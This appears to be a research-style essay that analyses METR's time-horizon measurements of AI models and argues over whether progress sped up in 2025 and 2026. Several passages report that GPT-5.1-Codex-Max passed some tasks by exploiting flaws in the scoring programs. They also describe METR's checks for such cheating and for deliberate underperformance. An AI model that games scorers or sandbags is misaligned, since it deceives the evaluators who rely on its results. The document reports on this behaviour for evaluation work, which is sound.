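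If the correlation between the errors were 0.5, neither GPT-5 nor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would rule out either line. If it were 0.9, GPT-5 would count against the 7-month line, because its horizon was 1.4 times the line's value, just outside the allowed range. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would count against the 4-month line, which was 1.6 times the model's horizon. A doubling time of about five months would fit both models. The 0.9 is only an illustration, but Kwa and colleagues describe the errors as "highly correlated", so a rate between the two lines is a reasonable reading of the 2025 results.

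The shared error cancels completely only if it affects both models in the same proportion. This is more plausible for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizons are similar, than for either of them paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon depends more on shorter tasks. For instance, when METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose much more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

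In September 2025, METR researcher David Rein told the AXRP podcast that the 4-month trend had so far predicted new models much better than the 7-month one. Rein's best guess was that growth was now on the faster trend, but with very low confidence, because fitting separate straight lines to 10 or 15 data points is "pretty sketchy".

### METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR tested how much the result depended on particular decisions, looking mainly for errors that would make the estimated horizon too short. Two of the changes it tried had large effects.

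| Treatment of the data | 50% horizon | Compared with the 7-month line | Compared with the 4-month line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 h 42 min | 21% above | 37% below |
| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 h 28 min | 55% above | 19% below |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min | 72% above | 11% below |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min | 135% above | 22% above |

The last two columns use the same lines for every comparison. This probably exaggerates the effect of the changes, because they might also have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, and the lines with it. Even so, decisions about a few tasks and runs had effects as large as the gap between the lines.

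A model can cheat by getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR used GPT-5 to screen the model's runs on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and METR's staff judged 14 of them to be real cheating. The same screening method had caught 95% of known cases from other models.

The 14 runs were about 4% of the total, but scoring them as failures shortened the estimated horizon by more than an hour and brought the top of its confidence interval down from ten hours to six. METR was right not to count them as successes, since a model that tricks the scoring program has not shown that it can do the work. But the model might have completed some of the tasks honestly if it had tried, so the horizon without cheating could be somewhat longer than 2 hours 42 minutes. The problem became more serious with later models. By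 June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

METR's staff found the seven faulty tasks by reading many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. Some of the tasks had ambiguous instructions, and others assumed tools that the model didn't have. METR warned that this kind of review is heavily biased because it only examines failures. It would miss any task that is too easy to pass, so removing the faulty tasks it finds can be expected to make the model look better.

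Removing them lengthened the horizons of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 28%. The shared error cancelled, so GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's lead stayed at about 18% on METR's first figures.

METR measured how much the model gained from more tokens by counting any run still unfinished at a given number of tokens as a failure. The model gained little from going beyond 5 million of its 32 million tokens, so a larger allowance would probably have made little difference.

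METR also tried Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold for programming, and estimated the model's horizon with it at under an hour. A simple scaffold that condenses the record of earlier steps to save space also seemed to do worse than METR's. METR couldn't run either on exactly the same tasks as its main evaluation, so these comparisons are rough.

METR (2026) compared scaffolds more carefully in February, using GPT-5 and the enlarged suite. Triframe, METR's usual scaffold for GPT-5, has the model propose several possible actions before each step, rate them, and carry out the best one, while Codex takes one action after another. Codex gave the longer horizon in only 14.5% of resamples, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Anthropic's Claude Code and in METR's simplest scaffold.

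The companies' own products may have done no better because people mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do further work if the user wanted it. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be better at using the Codex scaffold. The METR researcher who ran the comparison doubted that GPT-5-Codex would have more than twice the horizon. That makes a large error less likely, but a 50% gain would have been enough to move a model from one line to the other in August.

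METR also considered whether the estimate might be too low because the model had underperformed on purpose. It found no sign of this in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning, but described its evidence as weak.

### The shortage of long tasks

By METR's count, only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original suite would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only six of them and estimated the other eight.

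The shortage of long tasks matters even for a model with a horizon of two or three hours. To put an upper limit on a horizon, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail most of them. Because METR has so few of these, some of the simulated suites happen to leave out many of the tasks the model fails and include several copies of the ones it passes. The fitted curve then falls slowly and reaches 50% only at a much longer task length. The lower limit is less of a problem, because the suite has many tasks of between a few minutes and an hour.

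The intervals widened relative to the estimates as models improved. On METR's original tasks, the top of the interval was 1.7 times the central estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.0 times for GPT-5, 2.4 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (using its later estimate of 173 minutes) and 4.4 times for Claude Opus 4.5. The bottom stayed at about half the estimate for the first three models and fell to 38% for Opus 4.5. On the enlarged suite, which has about twice as many long tasks, the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell to 2.3 times the estimate.

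This made acceleration especially hard to measure, because the further a model was above the 7-month line, the fewer tasks METR had for estimating the gap.

### What Kwa thinks the figures can support

Thomas Kwa, who co-led the original study, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 because many people were overstating the precision of time horizons and drawing conclusions the evidence didn't fully support. Kwa used the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

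Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but Kwa still thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. By that standard, two of 2025's records mean very little. Grok 4's horizon was 16% longer than o3's, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's was at first estimated to be 18% longer than GPT-5's. GPT-5's horizon was 27% longer than Grok 4's, which is not much more.

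Some of the imprecision comes from choices about how to time people. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make the estimated task lengths about 25% longer. METR also ignores failed attempts. If someone gives up after five hours, the task probably takes more than five hours, so counting these attempts would lengthen the estimates too. Kwa thinks METR's choices were reasonable and that consistency matters most. A choice that lengthens every estimate by the same proportion doesn't change the doubling time.

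Kwa also warned against treating the time horizon as a measure of how much work AI can take over, because doubling the horizon doesn't double automation. Even if a model needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix. To work out how much a model speeds up research, one would need to know how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for results, checking them and doing the rest of the work themselves.

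Results from other kinds of work give further reason for caution. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. Price should be a fair guide to how long a job takes, and Kwa didn't know why models didn't do worse on the higher-priced jobs.

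Kwa still defends the long-run slope, a doubling every six to seven months, and the forecast that follows from it, a horizon of one working month in about 2030. Both depend on horizons that range over several orders of magnitude, so an error in any one matters little. Kwa says it makes no real difference whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

The same argument doesn't settle what happened in 2025, as a rough calculation shows. From GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon doubled 10.7 times in six years, or once every 6.7 months. If the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were wrong by a factor of two, the true doubling time would be 6.2 or 7.4 months. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, the horizon doubled only 1.3 times, or once every 4.1 months. If the estimate for GPT-5 were wrong by the same factor, the true doubling time would be 2.3 or 18 months.

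Kwa's note also mentions an objection from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, that applies particularly to the recent trend. Most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so if METR has consistently misjudged how long they take, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. This kind of error affects the newest models more than the older ones, so it doesn't cancel out. If METR's task lengths were correct at around one hour but 50% too long at around two hours, a model that was really on the 7-month line in August would have appeared to be on the 4-month line.

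It isn't clear which way such an error would go. Kwa and colleagues thought METR might be underestimating the length of the long tasks, because often fewer than half the people who tried them succeeded and only the times of successful attempts counted. That would mean progress was faster than it looked. But the METR statistician who later examined the model's assumptions thought the lengths of most of the longest tasks were probably overestimated, since the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

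## How the growth rate changes with the starting model and the task suite

A single model's time horizon is weak evidence about a trend, so people who argued about 2025 usually calculated the doubling time between two models. The result depends heavily on which two they chose. Greenblatt's suggestion of a single jump at o3, followed by growth at about the old pace, comes from starting at o3. Starting at Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released seven weeks earlier, gives a rate close to the 4-month line.

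### Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or from o3

As before, the doubling time between two models is $D = \text{days} / \log_2(H_2/H_1)$. On METR's original measurements (TH1), o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes, and GPT-5, released 113 days later, had a horizon of 138 minutes. The horizon grew by a factor of 1.47, or 0.554 of a doubling, so the doubling time is 113 / 0.554 = 204 days. The other rows of the table use the same formula.

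| From | To | Days | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 1.68 times | 68 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5 | 164 | 2.46 times | 126 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 268 | 3.09 times | 165 days |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 1.47 times | 204 days |
| o3 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 217 | 1.84 times | 247 days |

Both starting points skew the growth rate. o3 was well above the trend, so growth measured from it would look slow for almost any later model. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the last record before o3, counts the whole jump to o3 as part of the pace of 2025.

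A fairer comparison projects both growth rates forward from o3. At the long-run rate of one doubling every 207 days, GPT-5's horizon would have been 137 minutes, and at the 143-day rate that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 models, it would have been 163. The measured value was 138. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the two rates predict 194 and 269 minutes, and the measured value was 173. On the original measurements, then, a jump followed by the old pace describes the rest of the year much better than a lasting faster trend.

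Half a doubling is very little growth from which to estimate a doubling time. If METR had overestimated o3's time horizon by 10% relative to GPT-5's, the true doubling time would be 163 days, while a 10% underestimate would make it 271 days. Errors of that size are small compared with METR's confidence intervals.

Horizons would also keep the earlier gain if growth returned to the old pace. *METR Time Horizons* considers a case where the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 was temporary. Two years of doubling every three and a half months would still leave horizons about ten times as long as two years at the old rate, a gain equal to two years of normal progress. According to the post, companies got this gain almost free, because their spending on computing power had not grown faster than before. A single jump at o3 would have a similar but smaller effect, permanently putting the record about three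 and a half months ahead of the 7-month line.

### Comparing models from one company

The figure of 126 days also compares models from different companies, so some of the growth from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to OpenAI's GPT-5 may only reflect OpenAI's lead over Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.1 can be used to estimate how much, because Anthropic released it two days before GPT-5. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.1 was 158 days, so about a fifth of the doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 came from switching companies.

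The next table keeps to one company at a time, again with the original measurements.

| Company | From | To | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 min) | Claude Sonnet 4 (75 min) | 206 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 (75 min) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (122 min) | 185 days |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 min) | Claude Opus 4 (86 min) | 141 days |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (86 min) | Claude Opus 4.1 (114 min) | 184 days |
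| OpenAI | o1 (39 min) | o3 (94 min) | 104 days |
| OpenAI | o3 (94 min) | GPT-5 (138 min) | 204 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (138 min) | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (173 min) | 319 days |

The three Sonnet models are the closest thing to a like-for-like series. Their time horizons grew steadily, without a jump, doubling every 193 days, which is slightly faster than the 7-month line. The step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 looks faster, but Opus is a larger kind of model. OpenAI's models do fit Greenblatt's description well, with a fast step to o3 and slower steps after it.

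Anthropic's steady pace lasted until late November, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes, more than twice the horizon of Sonnet 4.5 eight weeks earlier. Extending the Anthropic series by those eight weeks shortens its doubling time from 193 days to 115. Each company's progress is uneven, and OpenAI's rapid gains in the spring and Anthropic's in November partly make up for slower periods at the other company. This is a good reason for METR to mix companies when it fits a line through many record models, but a weaker reason for comparing just two models from different companies.

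tdko compared GPT-5 with both o3 and xAI's Grok 4, which held the record in July, before GPT-5. The comparison with Grok 4 gives the most extreme result, a doubling time of 85 days, but only because xAI happened to release its model 29 days before OpenAI did.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers some later evidence from inside one company, using a capability index instead of time horizons. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as a single baseline for judging Anthropic's later progress. That fits the steady Sonnet series, but using a single baseline does not show that the pace was constant throughout that period.

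### The revised measurements of January 2026

At the start of 2026 it was still unclear whether growth had sped up. On 14 January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the record time horizon for the end of the year. Cotra recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra's median was 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster.

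METR published its revised measurements (TH1.1) the same month. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which left about 100 of the original 170 unchanged. The tasks it removed or changed mostly had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. METR also changed its figure for how long a person takes to complete 26 of them. It replaced Vivaria, its own software for running tests, with Inspect, an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute. METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models.

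In the table both lines start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revised horizon of 60 minutes. All horizons are in minutes.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | TH1.1 95% interval | Change | 7-month line | 4-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 | +7% | 60 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 | +29% | 71 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 58–170 | +18% | 80 | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 | +55% | 102 | 153 |

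GPT-5 moved from just below the 4-month line to 40% above it. Even the bottom of its revised interval is above the 7-month line, which had been well inside the original interval. (The starting value is uncertain too, so this doesn't rule out the slower line by itself.)

The doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 is 204 days on the original tasks and 137 days on the revised ones. Starting from o3's revised time horizon of 121 minutes, the old 207-day doubling time would give GPT-5 a horizon of 177 minutes, and the faster 143-day doubling time would give it 209. METR measured 214. GPT-5's result therefore fits the faster trend on the revised tasks, although it favoured a return to the old pace on the original ones.

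o3 still looks like a jump. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, the revised horizon doubled in about 50 days, far faster than afterwards. What has weakened is the second half of Greenblatt's suggestion, that growth then went back to its earlier rate.

This conclusion rests mainly on GPT-5's new estimate. METR had not yet re-measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in January. If that model's horizon rose by 55%, like GPT-5's, the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be 189 days; if it rose by 29%, like o3's, the doubling time would stay at 247 days. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, to 320 minutes, so the revision instead lengthens the doubling time between o3 and Opus 4.5, from 137 days to 158, which is still well short of seven months.

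METR attributes most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance in the runs, and only a small part to the new software. But a growth rate can change a lot even when the tasks stay the same. As a check, METR ran five models on the original tasks with both the old software, Vivaria, and the new software, Inspect. o3's horizon was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. The doubling time from o3 to Sonnet 4.5 is therefore 441 days with Vivaria and 155 with Inspect.

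Part of that difference may be real, since o3 and GPT-4o both scored significantly better with Vivaria. But on the enlarged suite, o3's time horizon was about the same with either program, at 116 and 119 minutes.

### Doubling times since 2023 and since 2024

A line fitted to many models is less fragile than a comparison of two, but the new tasks changed METR's fitted trends as well.

| Models included | TH1 doubling time | TH1.1 doubling time |
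|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | about 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed, partly because METR had to reuse the original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The shorter trends became steeper because the new suite lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. The estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and the estimate for a version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

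The lower figure for GPT-4 also counts against the view that GPT-5 showed progress slowing. With the revised horizons for GPT-4 and GPT-5, the doubling time between GPT-3 and GPT-4 rises from 6.5 to 7.4 months, while the doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 falls from 6.2 to 4.9 months. The 7.4-month figure is less certain because GPT-3's horizon still comes from the original suite.

METR warned that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it thought the new tasks probably differed slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would mean TH1.1 measures a slightly different trend. The revised doubling time since 2023 is just inside the original confidence interval. METR pointed out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for a completely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their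 tasks.

The figures since 2024 also don't show whether 2025 was one jump or a faster trend. A straight line through the 2024 and 2025 models would be steep in either case, because it spreads any jump across the whole period. METR gives no confidence intervals for these two figures.

METR has since updated its tasks again, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A trend that includes them may not match either of the earlier trends.

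### The fitting error that METR corrected in March 2026

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. Instead of simply finding the most likely horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$, its software had been maximising

$$10 \times L(h,\beta) - \beta^2$$

where $L$ is the weighted log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve fits the results. The second term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but METR had no good reason to push slopes towards zero. The correction replaced the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

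The penalty had made every curve too flat. This made the horizons of strong models, which pass most of the suite, too long, because a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length for them. It also made the horizons of weak models too short, so it exaggerated growth. According to METR, the correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

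In the worst case, GPT-5 would lose the full 20% and o3 would lose nothing. GPT-5's revised horizon would then be 171 minutes, and the doubling time between the two models would be 226 days, as slow as the old trend. METR found that the penalty had less effect on models in the middle of the range. If o3 and GPT-5 lost the same percentage, the doubling time would stay at 137 days. If GPT-5 lost 5% more than o3, it would be about 151 days.

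In its note on the correction, METR also tested other choices that might have affected the results. Most of the large effects were on Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model close to the limit of the task suite. When METR recalculated horizons as if every model had passed every task under 15 minutes, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, but the other models' horizons did not change substantially. Using only the private tasks, which models are less likely to have seen in training, generally changed 50% horizons by 5% to 10%. If the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to o3's changed by up to 10% in either direction, the doubling time between the two models would be 118 to 165 days.

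METR also used tasks that several people had completed to estimate the error in the human times, and found that 80% of single timings were within about a factor of three of the true length. For tasks whose length METR's researchers had guessed, the factor was four. METR then added further random errors to the task lengths, refitted the curves 200 times at each level of error, and measured how much the horizons rose. Extending that relationship back to zero error gives a corrected estimate of the horizon.

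For models before Opus 4.5, this made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon. That supports comparisons between o3 and GPT-5, but it only accounts for random errors and doesn't address Tom Cunningham's concern about long tasks being consistently misjudged.

Random errors in task length, however, consistently made the 80% horizons too short. METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve and tested how well each predicted results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. A version that gives every model the same slope predicted best, apparently because separate slopes added more noise than information. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. The slow growth of the 80% horizon between o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may therefore be partly due to noise in the slopes.

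### Whether equal ratios are equal steps

A doubling time treats growth from 4 minutes to 8 as equivalent to growth from 100 minutes to 200. In October 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. The re-analysis lets the data determine the shape:

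$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the ability of each AI model, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. All models share the same $\beta$ and $f$. A fuller version also gives each task its own difficulty and accounts for the tendency of repeated runs to agree. A model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

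The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. To check whether the flat stretch was a quirk of the data, the two statisticians divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions in twelve ways, and the curved versions did better than the straight one on all twelve. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of those horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals.

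The record models of 2025 were past this stretch, and the straight and curved versions nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the re-analysis gives no reason to change the growth rate from o3 to GPT-5. It also can't explain away the jump at o3, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of about an hour.

The growth rates measured since 2023 and 2024 are more affected by the flat stretch, because they start with models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o that were in or near it. A model whose horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 minutes has improved only slightly on tasks of any given length.

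But when the statisticians rescaled the ability figures $\alpha$ from their fuller model, these matched METR's published horizons for the record models almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.996), better than the statisticians' own corrected horizons did. METR's straight-line method draws on a model's results across the whole suite, and the flat stretch is only a small part of it. Equal ratios on METR's chart are close to equal gains in ability, even where they are not equal gains in task length, so the chart can still be used to compare the pace of ability gains in 2025 with that of earlier years.

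### Errors in the human times

The other re-analysis concerns the human times used to set task lengths. METR treats each task's length as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), instead carries the uncertainty in those lengths through to the horizons and doubling times. It accounts for failed human attempts, tasks that only a few people tried, and tasks whose length METR had to guess because nobody succeeded.

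The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons of individual models were much less stable. The confidence intervals became 14% wider, and counting failed attempts made horizons 28% to 47% longer. If METR's times were all too long or all too short, by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

This agrees with Kwa's view that the long-run slope is more reliable than any one model's horizon. But the 10% limit doesn't apply to comparisons of two models from 2025. If counting failed attempts lengthened o3's horizon by 28% and GPT-5's by 47%, their revised doubling time would fall from 137 days to 111. If the percentages were swapped, it would rise to 181.

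ErnestScribbler describes one bias that could change even the long-run doubling time. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are for a typical programmer. METR would then have underestimated the horizons of the newest models most, and growth in 2025 would have been faster than METR measured. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to test this, which would show who attempted which task.

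## What the models that followed showed

Re-analysing the 2025 data narrowed the range of possible growth rates but did not identify a single rate. Later models are a stronger test because the lines for 4-month and 7-month doubling times diverge quickly. The 4-month line was about twice as high as the 7-month line when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out in November 2025, and nearly five times as high a year later. The later gap is well beyond METR's usual error of about a factor of two.

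### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Mythos Preview

The record rose sharply on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. On METR's revised tasks (TH1.1), it had a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Google had released Gemini 3 Pro six days earlier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 followed in December. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR had measured all of them by 20 February, and Opus 4.6 had the longest time horizon. METR first estimated it at 14 hours 30 minutes. After correcting its fitting error in March, METR put it at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

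On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a larger Anthropic model. Its horizon was over 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

In the table, the 7-month and 4-month lines start at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's revised time horizon of 60 minutes. The 170-day line, which uses Greenblatt's forecast of the doubling time, starts at GPT-5's revised 214 minutes. All values are in hours. The table uses the date of METR's result for Mythos Preview, so the lines are slightly higher there than they were at the model's release.

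| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 7-month line | 170-day line | 4-month line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | about 12 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 May 2026 | over 16 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 12.1 |

The 7-month line did badly, falling below even the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. On METR's original tasks, no 2025 model's interval had been entirely above that line. The other two lines are inside Opus 4.6's interval, though Mythos Preview was above both. Greenblatt's rate, a doubling every 170 days, looks better here than it did as a forecast, because he started from GPT-5's original 137 minutes, which gives only 4.8 hours for Opus 4.6.

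METR was running out of tasks to measure these models with. According to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the horizons of the newest models depend heavily on estimated task lengths. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

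The 80% horizon grew much less. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's at 63 minutes, about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon. In November, METR had expected a ratio of about one to four for OpenAI's next models. Starting from GPT-5's original 25 minutes, Greenblatt's rate gives 53 minutes for Opus 4.6's release date. Starting from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 7-month line gives 46 minutes and the 4-month line gives 108.

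By this measure Opus 4.6 was only a little ahead of Greenblatt's forecast. METR's first figures imply that it had an 89% chance of completing a 15-minute task, barely above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 88%, but a 66% chance of completing a four-hour task, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Some of this pattern is an artefact, because the fitting error made curves too flat and the task suite had changed. Still, the 80% figures showed far less acceleration in February than the 50% figures did.

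### METR's worst case for April 2026

In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models in April 2026. That projection appears to have held for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which both had shorter horizons than Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon was about 12 hours. It is less clear whether it held for GPT-5.4, which METR added on 10 April. METR did not publish its warning about horizons above 16 hours until May, with Mythos Preview, which suggests that GPT-5.4 was below that level and therefore within the 20-hour limit METR used in its risk assessment.

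Anthropic moved faster, and both of its models were above the path implied by METR's worst case. METR's projection started, in effect, from the top of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's interval (350 minutes), dated 60 days before that model's release. A steady rise from there to the worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes on 19 April passes through about ten hours on 5 February and, if extended, reaches roughly 15 hours on 8 May. Opus 4.6's 12 hours was within the worst case for April, but the model came out in February.

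This comparison mixes two task suites, and the revised one gives longer horizons. The revision lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. Adjusting for an 11% difference would lower Opus 4.6's horizon to about 11 hours, still above the worst case, but adjusting for a 55% difference would put it well below. METR based its forecast on OpenAI's past growth and used it to judge the risk from OpenAI's models, so Opus 4.6's result doesn't mean the forecast failed. But the forecast turned out to be a poor guide to the best model from any company.

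METR's conclusion about danger had more room for error than its projection. One of the dangers it considered was AI speeding up researchers more than tenfold. A year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Researchers could work much faster without models improving in proportion, so this rate doesn't directly measure how much AI sped up researchers, but neither METR nor Anthropic reported a speedup close to tenfold.

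### Whether progress had changed pace

In August 2025, Greenblatt asked whether reinforcement learning had brought a single jump or a lasting faster trend. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis suggests that it brought both a jump and a faster trend. On three of the analysis's four measures, reasoning models started at a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The three measures were METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks.

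Epoch AI also repeated the analysis with different selections of models and reached the same broad conclusion. It was less sure of the cause, because companies began using more reinforcement learning at about the same time as they gave models more computing power to answer each question, and the two effects are hard to separate.

The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, had no such break. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not trained models for this kind of work, but it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, which suit reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI warns that progress in other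 abilities may not have sped up as much.

A forum post in February 2026 put the new pace at about tenfold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold on the 7-month line. It took METR's revised trends for recent models, with doubling times of three to four months, and used 3.5 months as a middle value:

$$2^{12/3.5} \approx 10.8$$

To check whether this was specific to METR's tasks, the author noted that the ECI had also started to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. But the author's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly once it took up a large share of their computing power. Greenblatt had the same reason for doubting that the pace of 2025 would last.

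The question of a jump came up again with Mythos Preview. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July, Wiblin says the model gained about six months of progress in three months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Over the next two months, Anthropic's models returned to the earlier rate. Wiblin attributes the jump to Anthropic having trained a much bigger model from scratch, rumoured to have five times as many parameters as the previous generation. If he is right, similar jumps should follow every year or two, whenever companies have enough chips for another such run.

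METR's later assessment of Anthropic points to a more lasting change. Its central estimate is that Anthropic's benchmark progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was from March 2024 to October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). Mowshowitz gives a range of about 1.3 to 3. In the earlier period, the horizons of Anthropic's Sonnet models doubled every 193 days. If horizons sped up by the same factor as the index, they would now double about every 102 days.

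The cause of the speed-up remains uncertain. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research explains most of it, but a larger model could raise the average in the same way. Outsiders can't weigh the two explanations properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR updated its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026, using tasks much longer than any in its earlier suites. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and says recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week. At that rate horizons grow tenfold a year, so the slowdown that the February post expected had not yet begun.

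This result favors the steeper of the two lines from March 2025. Extended to 20 November 2026, the 4-month line reaches 37 hours, close to a 40-hour week, while the 7-month line reaches just under eight hours. "About a working week" is a rough figure from a different set of tasks, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of five for the models to be on the 7-month line.

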